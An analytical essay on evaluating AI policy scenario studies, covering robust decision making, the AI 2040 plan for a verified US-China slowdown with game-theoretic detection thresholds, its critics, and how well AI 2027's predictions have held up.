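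Suppose the ministry runs its plan for 50 inspectors through 1,000 futures and it fails in 120. The software finds 110 futures in which somebody steals a model before the inspectors finish training, and the plan fails in 96 of them. Early theft therefore accounts for 80 per cent of the failures. This scenario comes from the plan's weakness, so a different plan would produce a different scenario. A workshop would have chosen its scenarios before testing the plan.

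The ministry could respond by training 50 inspectors and paying 150 accountants and nuclear inspectors to learn the basics, so it can call them up after a theft. If this plan scores 78, 52 and 40 in the three scenarios, its worst regret is 12. If the slow scenario has an 80 per cent probability, the plan's average score is 71.6, close to the average for waiting. Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005), in *Shaping the Future*, recommend adaptive policies like this, such as a climate policy with a "safety valve" that keeps emissions cuts from becoming too expensive. But an adaptive plan works only if somebody notices the theft and a later minister pays for the call-up. If that happens half the time, the score for theft falls from 40 to about 27.

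Robust decision making needs a model that can score plans, and there is no good one for AI. GATE, Epoch AI's growth model, leaves out competition between companies, for instance. If officials make up the scores, a thousand runs only repeat their opinions. Plans for AI are also harder to score than plans for flood barriers, because an AI company can respond to inspectors by moving its research abroad. The score in each cell should describe the result after everyone has reacted to the plan.

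Policy writers who look for "low-regret" measures can also overlook how other actors will respond. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues require every measure to have little downside, or clear benefits, even if automated AI research never becomes dangerous. Faster work on ways to verify AI agreements easily meets that test. They also want the United States to extend its lead over China, to gain time and bargaining power. The downside of that measure depends heavily on how China responds. If China speeds up too, the regret could be largest in the futures where automated AI research does become dangerous.

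### Writing the story in which a plan works

A single detailed story can follow those reactions. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes that anyone with a policy try to write a plausible scenario in which the policy makes the world better. It argues that many proposals for managing advanced AI fail this test. The test is strict because the writer has to explain what happens at each step, including the difficult ones.

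Someone who calls for the democratic, multinational development of AI may find, on trying to describe it, that they have expressed approval of democracy without proposing a policy. Other proposals depend on a bad analogy. Retraining helped workers after earlier waves of automation, but a writer who assumes that AI can do all office work has to say which jobs people would retrain for, and how long the same AI would take to learn those jobs. "Beat China" doesn't specify what to do with a lead. If America develops advanced AI a year before China, the writer has to decide how America uses that year.

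A policy can also miss the main problem. *Scenario Scrutiny* tests a law that makes AI companies pay for harm against the middle of AI 2027, when OpenBrain must either keep using an AI it doesn't trust or let a Chinese rival two months behind catch up. The law might have stopped some risky products earlier, but it hardly affects this choice. The objection is unfair if the main danger is criminals misusing AI, since courts would still be working and companies would still fear them. The AI Futures Project accepts this, and suggests that people with modest proposals write a scenario in which their proposal makes a difference, then ask how unrealistic they had to make it.

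The most useful question is "Is the world in equilibrium?" To answer it, the writer picks a date in the story and looks for an actor who could do better by acting differently. If there is one, the story should have it do so or explain why it doesn't. Treaties often fail this check because the writer forgets that the countries were racing before they signed and may still want to. The check depends on having the right payoffs, and these can include a president's pride. It can therefore apply even to leaders such as Donald Trump, although a commenter on the post called it useless for them because his tariffs seem to follow his moods more than any national interest. The harder problem is that outsiders don't know how much a leader's pride affects his decisions.

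The writers caught a mistake this way. They wanted America and China to agree to a pause before AI could automate coding, but then noticed that neither country could check whether the other had paused, because much of the equipment for doing so didn't exist. So they added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it.

AI Futures Project acknowledges drawbacks to writing scenarios as stories. A story doesn't show which details matter or how sure the writer is of them, and a busy official can't skim it. Writing one can make the writer more confident while leaving the confusing parts unexamined. The greatest risk is becoming attached to a single future, so a plan that works in one story still has to be tested in others. AI Futures Project compares a scenario to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid, which the client should ask for but which isn't enough to earn the contract.

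### Eleven years of agreed delay

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published its own entry, *AI 2040*, by Thomas Larsen and five co-authors including Kokotajlo and Lifland. It describes how an agreement between America and China could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The announcement, also titled *AI 2040*, presents the proposal, Plan A, as a recommendation rather than a prediction and calls it "the least bad plan we currently know of".

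Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, works through the text and its supplements for a Japanese consultancy. The authors keep revising their figures, and his come from the version online in early October. The main steps are:

- In 2029 a new American president proposes a deal and China accepts. Both pause all new training of AI models but go on using the ones they have.
- During the first year, owners of large data centres and their suppliers declare what they have bought and sold, and each country inspects the other's sites. By the end, each is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 per cent of its AI computing power.
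- In 2030 research resumes. Companies must publish almost all of it, and dozens of them catch up with the leaders.
- In 2035 AI matches the best human experts in every field. Progress stops there while researchers work out how to make AI trustworthy.
- In 2040 regulators cautiously allow work on superintelligence.

Verification depends on chips because they are hard to make and hide. A few factories produce nearly all of them, and a large data centre uses as much electricity as a city. Within a year, inspectors account for every company with more than about $18 million of AI chips. Satellite images help find some of the chips with no clear owner, and governments offer money and an amnesty for the rest. Devices in the data centres then confirm that nobody is secretly training a new model.

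Under Plan A, if the deal between America and China breaks down, each country can quickly deprive the other of much of its computing power, an arrangement called mutually assured compute destruction. China builds its new data centres in Canada and America builds its own in Mongolia, where the other could seize them. Each would rather destroy its own machines than let the other take them. The idea resembles Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, promoted by the Center for AI Safety, in which states deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. Under Plan A, the countries agree in advance where the vulnerable machines will be.

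### Five plans and their odds

The story branches in 2029, and Plan A is one of several options. The table below shows Lifland's estimates, as Hamamoto reports them, of how each would turn out if America attempted it from early that year. The last column gives the range of five authors' estimates of how likely each plan is to be the one that happens.

| Plan | What America does | Chance that AI with the wrong goals doesn't take over | Chance of a great future | Chance that it happens |
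|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Agrees a verified slowdown with China | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B | Sabotages China's AI projects and spends the time gained on safety | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+ | Slows its own companies by law | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C | Leaves the leading company to spend some of its lead on safety | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D | Races at nearly full speed | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

All five authors think Plan D is the most likely. They give Plan A slightly lower odds than the 5 to 20 per cent in Rodriguez and Cox's podcast notes. Lifland says he has very little confidence in the exact numbers but is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D.

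A plan with a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening can still be worth working for. On Lifland's figures, moving 10 percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A would cut the chance of a takeover by 4.7 points. The authors disagree about the size of the benefit. They put the chance of avoiding a takeover at 70 to 81 per cent under Plan A, but at anywhere from 10 per cent (Kokotajlo) to 55 per cent (Ryan Greenblatt) under Plan D. Someone who accepts Greenblatt's estimate should be willing to give up much less for the agreement.

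Plan S, an indefinite halt, has no row in Lifland's comparison. Hamamoto called it extreme, then corrected himself because the authors think it might be better than Plan A. They still prefer Plan A because they expect even a well-run halt to collapse within a decade or so, and the race would then restart with less safety research done. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further into the legal details of a halt, with the full text of a draft treaty and a series of stages leading up to it. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thezvi reports that Nate Soares of MIRI doubts Plan A would work as written. Soares thinks it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to Plan S.

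### Who would sign?

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, describes an unusual rule under which America makes only good choices in the story, while every other country follows its own interests and cheats when that benefits it. This is reasonable in a recommendation to American officials, who can treat their own decision as open. But it leaves untested whether America, the country with the most to give up, would keep to the plan if it also followed its own interests.

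In the two-developer game, each side either waits for safety tests or hurries, and loses L in a disaster. Suppose winning is worth 100 and A is ahead, so that it would win 80 per cent of the time if both hurried and avoided disaster. With the 30 per cent risk of disaster, racing is worth 0.7 × 0.8 × 100 = 56, minus 0.3L, to A. A treaty that gives both an equal chance is worth 50 to each. A therefore prefers the treaty only if it believes L is above 20, whereas B, which can expect at most 14 from racing, prefers the treaty at any L.

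Alexander thinks China would welcome an enforced tie because it is losing. But the deal in the story, by Hamamoto's account, leaves America ahead, with 35 per cent of the world's computing power and robots to China's 20 per cent and everyone else's 45 per cent. Some of the critics thezvi quotes expect China to accept nothing less than equality and America to insist on staying ahead. If both expectations are right, the two countries would not sign any division. He replies that agreements often look impossible until the pressure is great enough. In September 2026 the leaders were at least due to discuss the subject, and Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) advised readers not to rely on the two to slow AI down, but not to rule it out.

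### How good do the inspectors have to be?

Once both have signed, each can wait as promised or hurry in secret. Suppose that the other side notices in time with probability *d* and hurries too. The cheat then gets 35 − 0.3L, as in any race between equals. If nobody notices, it gets the 64 − 0.2L of a developer that hurries alone. Keeping the agreement is worth 50, so cheating doesn't pay when

*d* × (35 − 0.3L) + (1 − *d*) × (64 − 0.2L) ≤ 50, which simplifies to *d* ≥ (14 − 0.2L)/(29 + 0.1L).

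For the agreement to hold, the chance of timely detection has to be at least 12 per cent when L is 50 and 48 per cent when L is 0. A government that sees no danger in AI would therefore still keep the deal if it had about an even chance of being caught. When L is above 70, neither side wants to hurry alone, so the agreement holds without inspectors. These thresholds assume that a secret project wins 80 per cent of the time when it avoids disaster. If it always won, the required chance of detection would be 40 per cent when L is 50 and 67 per cent when L is 0.

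"In time" may mean several years. Alexander reports the authors' calculation that a country which hid 1.5 per cent of its chips would need more than ten years to turn them into a decisive advantage. (The 1.5 per cent is his figure. The main text has about 1 per cent.) The next table shows how likely inspectors must be to find the project in each year, if that chance stays constant:

| Cost of a disaster (L) | Detection needed in total | Each year, if cheating takes 10 years | Each year, if cheating takes 2 years |
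|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48% | 6% | 28% |
| 25 | 29% | 3% | 15% |
| 50 | 12% | 1% | 6% |

The plan's safety depends mostly on a hidden project being slow. Inspectors with a 6% chance of finding it each year are good enough if they have a decade, but not if someone finds a way to train powerful AI on a few thousand chips.

### Punishment that arrives too late

Diplomats usually hope to deter cheating by threatening consequences, such as sanctions or the end of the agreement, and in many treaties this works. Suppose the two developers played the game every year, with L at 0. A developer that cheated would gain 14 in the first year, because hurrying alone is worth 64 and waiting is worth 50. If the other side then hurried every year in reply, the cheat would get 35 a year instead of 50, so in a single year of punishment it would lose 15, more than it had gained.

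A country that secretly builds superintelligence might win permanently. If it can then disable its rival's weapons and computers, the rival won't be able to punish it afterward. Even a threat of ten years of sanctions, worth 150 in the game, wouldn't deter the cheat, because it would face them only if it failed to win. Only the prospect of being discovered in time, or of suffering an unavoidable loss before it wins, can deter it.

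The data centres in Canada and Mongolia are meant to supply that loss. If a cheat caught in time ended up with 10 instead of 35, the chance of detection needed at L = 0 would fall from 48 to 26 per cent. The threat is also fairly believable, because each side would want to carry it out once the deal had failed. But neither side can punish a project it hasn't found, and both countries would now lose their machines in a false alarm. Canadians would also have to agree, and Kyle Corbitt, another of the critics thezvi quotes, couldn't see them letting China build thousands of data centres in a place chosen because America could easily seize the centres.

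### What the critics attacked

The detection threshold doesn't answer Friedman's objection in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. He argues that monitoring can show that a state has broken a rule, but can't give the state a reason to keep accepting the rules as its leaders, technology and relative strength change. He adds that both sides must still trust the first declarations, the inspectors and whoever settles disputes.

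The payoffs in the game are fixed, so it can't be used to answer him. After signing the deal in 2029, America would hold two presidential elections before 2040. If each had a 90 per cent chance of producing a president who kept the deal, it would have an 81 per cent chance of surviving both. China's leaders could change their minds as well. Alexander himself regards collapse as the main risk of going too slowly. The American and Russian treaties on long-range nuclear weapons lasted for decades before they lapsed in 2026, but the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

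The LessWrong post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* calls the plan half a deal because it has no procedures for making decisions. For example, if American regulators judged a model safe in 2033 and Chinese regulators didn't, somebody would have to decide whether it could run. A dispute like that could end the agreement even if nobody cheated.

On LessWrong, a reader of AI Futures Project's announcement argued that controls on chips won't help if researchers discover algorithms that can produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and that requiring everyone to publish their research could speed up that discovery. This reader would punish researchers for sharing such discoveries. A reply pointed out that Plan A tries to hold algorithms back and get most of its progress from more chips, partly because a government can't withdraw an idea the way it can switch off a data centre. One of the plan's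 authors was open to stricter controls on research but worried that they would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe. Another reader noted that if only the two governments knew the efficient method, each could use it without the other finding out. Neither side of the discussion has shown how to keep the time needed for cheating from falling towards two years or less.

The technologist Ramez Naam called the proposals well meant but a recipe for authoritarianism, and said they violate the spirit of the US Constitution's protections for speech and against searches. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that technology companies tend to describe ordinary regulation as dictatorship. This is persuasive for chips, since an $18 million threshold doesn't affect anyone's laptop, but less so for compulsory publication of research. Alexander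 also concedes in his introduction that once ordinary laboratory computers can train dangerous AI, stopping it might take measures that look authoritarian. He treats this as a reason to finish within a few decades.

Many critics don't believe that superintelligence is coming soon, so they have no reason to want such a plan. The economic projections added to their doubts, with output growing by about 50 per cent in 2032 alone. Hamamoto quotes James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, who doubted that any such scenario "isn't really science fantasy". The authors admit that these numbers are uncertain, and thezvi thinks the plan would survive much slower growth. It probably would, but growth also pays for the dividend that every American adult receives, starting at $45,000 a year, and without it voters would have less reason to support the deal.

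Buterin, who had criticised AI 2027, wasn't sure which side was right about the pace of AI. He suggested that both sides agree now on events that would make everyone more willing to slow down, such as unemployment above 25 per cent. Sceptics could accept because they expect the events never to happen. But as thezvi says, it is hard to find anyone who could make that promise and be relied on to keep it.

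Richard Ngo, who had helped improve the plan, complained that readers can't tell which parts are goals and which are included for realism. Larsen referred him to a supplement that separates them. When Semafor's *View* compared the plan to a fairy tale, Kokotajlo said the aim had been careful analysis rather than persuasion, and hoped that people with more political skill would build on it.

### Starting at home

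The authors' largest revision came in August 2026. According to Hamamoto, they now say it may be better to begin with American law and extend it to other countries later, reversing the story's order. They offered tentative options: a temporary pause, a rule that companies use perhaps 70 per cent of their computing power to serve customers and 25 per cent for safety work they publish, or a ban on using any model less than nine months old to automate AI research. Outside assessors could also enforce a limit on risk.

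A country that slows down alone risks being overtaken. The authors argue that China would slow down too, because it would have weaker American models to learn from and fewer algorithms to steal. In the two-developer game with L at 50, waiting is the better choice if the rival copies that choice at least 62 per cent of the time, so the argument could work. But it requires China to depend heavily on American research. The authors also don't claim to have worked out these options as fully as Plan A.

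Starting at home would also save time. In testimony to the US Senate on 30 September, Kokotajlo gave an even chance that AI will automate all AI research by the end of 2028. He recommended more openness about what companies are doing, and a cut in the share of computing power they use for AI research from about half to something like 10 per cent. If his estimate is right, an agreement signed in 2029 has an even chance of coming too late. Alexander expects the monitoring equipment alone to take one or two years to develop. The science ministry would also be late, since inspectors it recruits in June 2027 won't finish training until the middle of 2030.

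## Judging whether a scenario study was any good

Events through the end of 2028 won't show whether Kokotajlo's even odds were right. A whole scenario study gives readers more to check than a single probability does. They can ask whether events matched the story, whether anyone made better decisions because of it, and whether outsiders could test the reasoning.

A scenario study can match events well but fail to improve decisions, or the reverse. Shell's planners foresaw higher oil prices, but the same reasoning encouraged the company's failed investment in nuclear reactors. A warning that persuades people to prevent a disaster won't match events, because it improved their decisions.

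### How the authors graded AI 2027

AI 2027 contains enough dates and figures for its authors to check their own predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimates that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 per cent of the pace in the story. It rates most of the other predictions as on pace, but acknowledges that some were easy because they were already true when the story came out.

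The pace compares how fast something changed with how fast it changed in the story. If a company's revenue doubles in six months in the story but takes nine in reality, the pace is 6 ÷ 9, or 67 per cent. Here are some of the predictions behind the February 2026 grading:

| | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in software | 85 per cent by mid-2025, up from 72 | 74.5 per cent |
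| Leading company's annual revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead over other American companies | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

AI 2027's forecast of METR's time horizons received two grades. Actual time horizons grew at 104 per cent of the pace in a typical run of its 2025 model in which a superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, but at only 66 per cent of the pace on the published graph, which contained an error. The first figure is a better test of the model, while the second is a fairer grade for the publication because readers saw the graph.

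The authors then use the overall pace to adjust the story's dates. The start of 2027 came 21 months after publication, and at 65 per cent of the story's pace those 21 months take about 32. The rapid take-off that fills 2027 in the story would therefore run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and research staff shifts that range to mid-2028 to mid-2030.

The 65 per cent depends partly on how the authors averaged. Seven of the 15 measurable predictions were about computing power, so they gave each category equal weight, which produced figures between 58 and 66 per cent. Treating the 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84. Their reason for preferring categories is sensible, because they are less sure what a given amount of computing power can achieve than how much of it there will be. But the choice can move the take-off by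 a year or more, even before any allowance for slower growth:

| Pace | Take-off begins | Take-off ends |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | April 2028 | December 2029 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

### The score that matters most

The plot depends above all on how much AI speeds up research on AI software, and that prediction scored only 17 per cent. The figure confused people in a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, where Kokotajlo and Lifland explained that it mostly reflects a change of mind about the starting point.

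Suppose, using invented numbers, that they believed AI made research 1.3 times as fast in April 2025 and predicted that this would rise to 1.6 times by the grading date. They now think the true figures were 1.05 and 1.35. The speed-up therefore rose by 0.3, as predicted, but measured from the original 1.3 it rose by only 0.05, or 17 per cent of the predicted rise. The revised figures support the predicted trend, but a speed-up that starts lower and grows at the same rate will still reach any given level later.

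Nobody has measured the speed-up well. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced programmers took longer when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites a later METR study that found programmers working 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI, though METR thinks its figures are too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The update also cites an April 2026 survey in which Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 4 times. Kokotajlo estimates a speed-up of 2 times for coding. Grading this prediction therefore largely means comparing one guess with another.

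### A higher mark on a different exam

The same August update raised the overall pace to roughly 70 to 90 per cent, and Kokotajlo uses about 75. But the update used a different set of predictions. It dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included the large miss on SWE-bench, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power. It also left out the leading Chinese company's computing budget, for lack of data.

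Dropping old predictions is reasonable when estimating how fast AI is moving now. It doesn't necessarily make the scenario look more accurate, since most of the predictions about computing power had done well. But the rise from 65 to 75 per cent doesn't show that progress sped up by that much, and a grade for the whole scenario should still count the old misses.

The update acknowledges errors in the story's account of mid-2026. As far as the authors know, China has not merged its AI projects, and they don't think OpenAI or Anthropic is as secure as the story's OpenBrain. Their largest error concerned public attention to AI, which had not risen at all in the survey they chose to track. They wonder whether they should have chosen another measure, because AI seems much more prominent to them than it did a year earlier.

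A reader objected that people who work on AI mostly hear from others who care about it, and that the public had largely ignored the break-in at Hugging Face. One author accepted that, without other evidence, readers should trust the survey over his impressions. A scenario team can add a second measure if the first turns out badly, but it should report both.

### What outsiders found

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an early outside review, concluded that reality was only about a month behind the story, because everything placed in August 2025 had essentially happened by the end of September. The end of August was five months after publication and the end of September was six, so a one-month delay means a pace of about 83 per cent, which is closer to 65 per cent than "a month behind" suggests.

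*AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), by someone with no connection to the project, follows 53 predictions. In April 2026 it listed 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as "emerging" and 9 as not yet testable. Its headline figure is that 27 of the 53, or 51 per cent, were at least on track. Excluding the nine not yet testable raises this to 61 per cent, and excluding the "emerging" ones as well raises it to 87 per cent. The tracker used the AI Futures Project's grades to calibrate some of its own, so its results are only partly independent.

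He noticed that dangers were arriving earlier than the story's dates, while most capabilities were arriving later. For example, Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown security flaws by itself, about a year before an AI does so in the story. This pattern would be useful to a security agency, but a single average hides it.

Some matches depend on how generous the grader is. In AI 2027, people sympathetic to AI safety lose their jobs or their influence at OpenBrain in May 2027. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) compares this with the Pentagon's decision in February 2026 to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused some of its terms. A judge later blocked the decision. A generous grader could count this as a correct prediction of something that happened more than a year early, while a strict one would say that a government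 punishing a company is a different event from a company removing its staff. FutureSearch, whose forecasters had contributed to AI 2027's timelines, admits that it can't measure how many details of a story were right.

Simply counting hits also favors vague forecasts. Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vaguer claims are more likely to come true, so the team aimed to make the story as plausible as possible for its level of detail. "AI will affect national security" would have counted as a hit without being useful to anyone. A fairer test would compare AI 2027 with equally specific forecasts written at the same time.

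### Why a good 2025 says little about 2027

People who disagree about 2027 often expected much the same 2025, so a scenario's early successes can be weak evidence for its later predictions. Suppose someone thinks a fast take-off and a slow one are equally likely, and the early predictions had an 80 per cent chance of coming roughly true if the take-off is fast and 70 per cent if it is slow. When they come true, the probability of a fast take-off rises only from 50 to 53 per cent. If a fivefold speed-up of AI research in 2027 had a 40 per cent chance under the fast view and 2 per cent under the slow one, seeing it happen would raise that probability from 50 to 95 per cent.

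Second Thoughts similarly argues that the rival views make nearly the same predictions until AI is very capable. In an earlier wording, the predictions didn't differ at all until then. Lifland objected because he expects useful evidence sooner, though finding it may take careful experiments. Another commenter described AI 2027 as two stories joined together, with fairly ordinary progress until early 2027 and then a sudden leap. Accurate predictions about the ordinary progress wouldn't validate the predicted leap.

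Even a benchmark that everyone trusts may do little to settle disagreements about when advanced AI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that someone can expect advanced AI to arrive late without expecting slow progress on benchmarks, because she thinks benchmarks measure the wrong thing. Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote the same scenario and graded the same events, yet a reader of the August update noticed that their dates for AI that beats top experts were no closer together than before. Lifland called this somewhat concerning.

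Kokotajlo's 2021 post "What 2026 Looks Like" is better evidence of his skill. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he got it all right, then lists exceptions. American limits on chip exports to China came in late 2022 instead of mid-2024, AI beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy about three years earlier than he predicted, and the wave of AI propaganda he expected did not appear. Scott Alexander, who wrote that assessment, also worked on AI 2027. The 2021 post also became famous after it did well, so a proper comparison would include the forgotten posts from that year.

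### Did anyone decide better?

Most claims that scenario planning improves decisions come from companies and consultants describing their own successes, which are hard to verify, as Shell's case shows. A few researchers have run experiments. In *Cognitive Benefits of Scenario Planning* (2013), Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf tested it on management students, who didn't have to live with the results of their decisions. Meissner and Wulf reported that scenario planning made the students less likely to be swayed by how a problem was worded, and improved their decisions compared with conventional planning tools.

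Shardul Phadnis and colleagues (2015) tested working experts in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*. The experts judged possible investments before and after working with scenarios. Using several scenarios made them favour more flexible investments, but it didn't consistently raise or lower their confidence. Their opinion of an investment also changed depending on how useful it would be in the scenario they had been considering. Whoever selects the scenarios can therefore influence the decision, even if every scenario is plausible.

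Neither experiment followed real decisions for years to see how they turned out. Comparing organisations that use scenarios with those that don't is no substitute, because a company that can afford a planning department probably has other advantages. A randomised trial would avoid this problem but would have to be large. If scenarios raised the share of good decisions from 50 to 60 per cent, researchers would need nearly 400 organisations in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level.

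Even then, they would have to decide what counts as good. In the science ministry's table, waiting scores 90 if AI research is automated slowly and 10 if a hostile state steals a model. A minister who waits and sees no theft may have made a poor decision and been lucky.

A ministry can check whether a study changed its decision. Before reading the scenarios, each official could write down how many inspectors to recruit, the main reason, and what evidence would change the number. They could answer again afterwards and a year later. If every answer stays the same, the study may have reassured or entertained people, but it probably didn't affect the plan. If the answers change, the ministry can ask which scenario changed them and whether the change was justified. This takes an hour, but it wouldn't prove that the new plan is better.

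Sarma and colleagues say decision-makers have historically underused forecasts. A study that nobody uses can't improve a decision, however accurate it is.

### Could a reader check the reasoning?

Computing researchers are using scenarios more often. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) reviews 59 full papers that explored the future effects of emerging technologies. The papers came from a search of the Association for Computing Machinery's library, which returned 555 records published between January 2015 and January 2025. An average of two of these papers a year appeared between 2015 and 2020, compared with 15 in 2024. Of the 59, 21 were mainly about AI.

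The largest group, 22 papers, used scenarios to learn what people need and value. Others helped marginalised groups imagine technologies of their own (12), encouraged ethical reflection (10), looked for threats (10) or explored reactions to novel inventions (5). In one study, social housing tenants discussed the security of smart devices in their homes. The researchers wanted to know what worried the tenants, so later changes to the devices would not make it a bad study.

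Barnett and colleagues recorded who wrote and evaluated the scenarios, how they produced them, what the scenarios contained, and how much say participants had. In 64 per cent of the papers, people without professional expertise helped to write the scenarios or evaluated ones that experts had written. But participants had control over the whole process in only five papers. Language models wrote the scenarios in two of the papers reviewed.

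Barnett and colleagues did not record whether events later matched a scenario or whether anyone changed a product or policy because of it. Their review therefore gives a good picture of who takes part, but it can't show which methods work. They did make their own choices easy to check, though. Two of them screened abstracts separately until they agreed almost perfectly, and they published their coding.

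AI 2027 does fairly well by this standard. Its forecasts and code were published, which made it possible to find the errors in them. The team also disclosed in August that Lifland had seen a simple model's results before choosing some of his inputs, which is awkward but useful to know. Other parts of the story are harder to check. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* complained that a claim such as "the model was aligned" can't be graded until something goes wrong.

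Open reasoning can still be wrong, but it helps people find the errors. Another comment on the same post quotes a review of an earlier forecast that the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra made. According to the review, she was close on spending and the price of computing, but assumed that algorithms improved by 30 per cent a year when the figure was about 200 per cent. Over five years, the first rate gives a 3.7-fold gain and the second a 243-fold gain. Her estimate came mainly from one paper about an easy task. She had said she was least sure of this input, so critics knew to check it.

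Sarma and colleagues want independent institutions to test influential forecasts against events, as is done with climate models. The most thorough grading of AI 2027 so far comes from the people who wrote it. They have been fairly hard on themselves, but they still chose which predictions to count.

### A warning that can change its own subject

In May 2025 the US vice-president, JD Vance, told Ross Douthat of the New York Times that he had read AI 2027 and was worried about the technology. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might keep going, which could leave Americans at the mercy of Chinese AI.

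Some critics say this is a case of a warning about racing becoming a reason to race. That could happen in the two-developer game, where a developer waits only if it is confident enough that its rival will wait too. Raising the loss from a disaster from 100 to 150 lowers the confidence it needs from 60 per cent to 20. Suppose a frightening story raises a leader's estimate of the loss by that much, but also cuts her confidence that the rival will wait from 70 per cent to 15. Her confidence is now below even the lower threshold, so she switches from waiting to hurrying, although she fears the technology more than before.

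Vance's answer is weak evidence that AI 2027 had this effect on him. In February 2025, two months before it appeared, he had told an AI summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. That existing view may have shaped how he read the story. His answer also left open the possibility of a pause, which he had not done in Paris. To measure the story's influence, someone would need to ask officials about pausing before and after they read it, and ask a similar group who hadn't read it.

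Readers' reactions complicate grading too. Suppose a study gives a 60 per cent chance that spies will steal a model, and the company responds by improving its security until the chance is 20 per cent. If no theft follows, a grader will probably mark the study down for a prediction that helped make the theft less likely. Writers can reduce this problem by recording what they expect to happen if nobody reacts to the study, then listing the reactions they know about.

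The AI Futures Project now states that its forecasts are conditional on AI advancing as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. This makes the forecast dates easier to interpret, but nobody will be able to score them directly if governments do step in.

### Five faults to look for

A reader can't wait until 2036 to decide whether to rely on a study. These faults are visible on the day it comes out:

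| Fault | How it shows | How to repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed selection | The study presents five scenarios but doesn't say what the writers rejected or why | Publish the candidate drivers, the exclusion rules and an example of what each rule removed |
| An actor who ignores its incentives | On some date in the story, a company or government could clearly do better by acting differently | Let it make the better move and rewrite what follows, or explain what stops it |
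| A choice with no chooser | The text asks which future "we" want, but nobody in it could bring that future about | Say who would have to act, what they would gain by backing out and who would notice, or present the future as one to prepare for |
| Correlated axes | Two of the four quadrants are very unlikely, or two drivers rise and fall together across the whole set | Replace one axis, or add a scenario that separates the two drivers |
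| No warning signs | Readers couldn't tell which scenario they were in until it was too late to act | For each scenario, name a dated event that is much likelier there than in the others and leaves time to respond |
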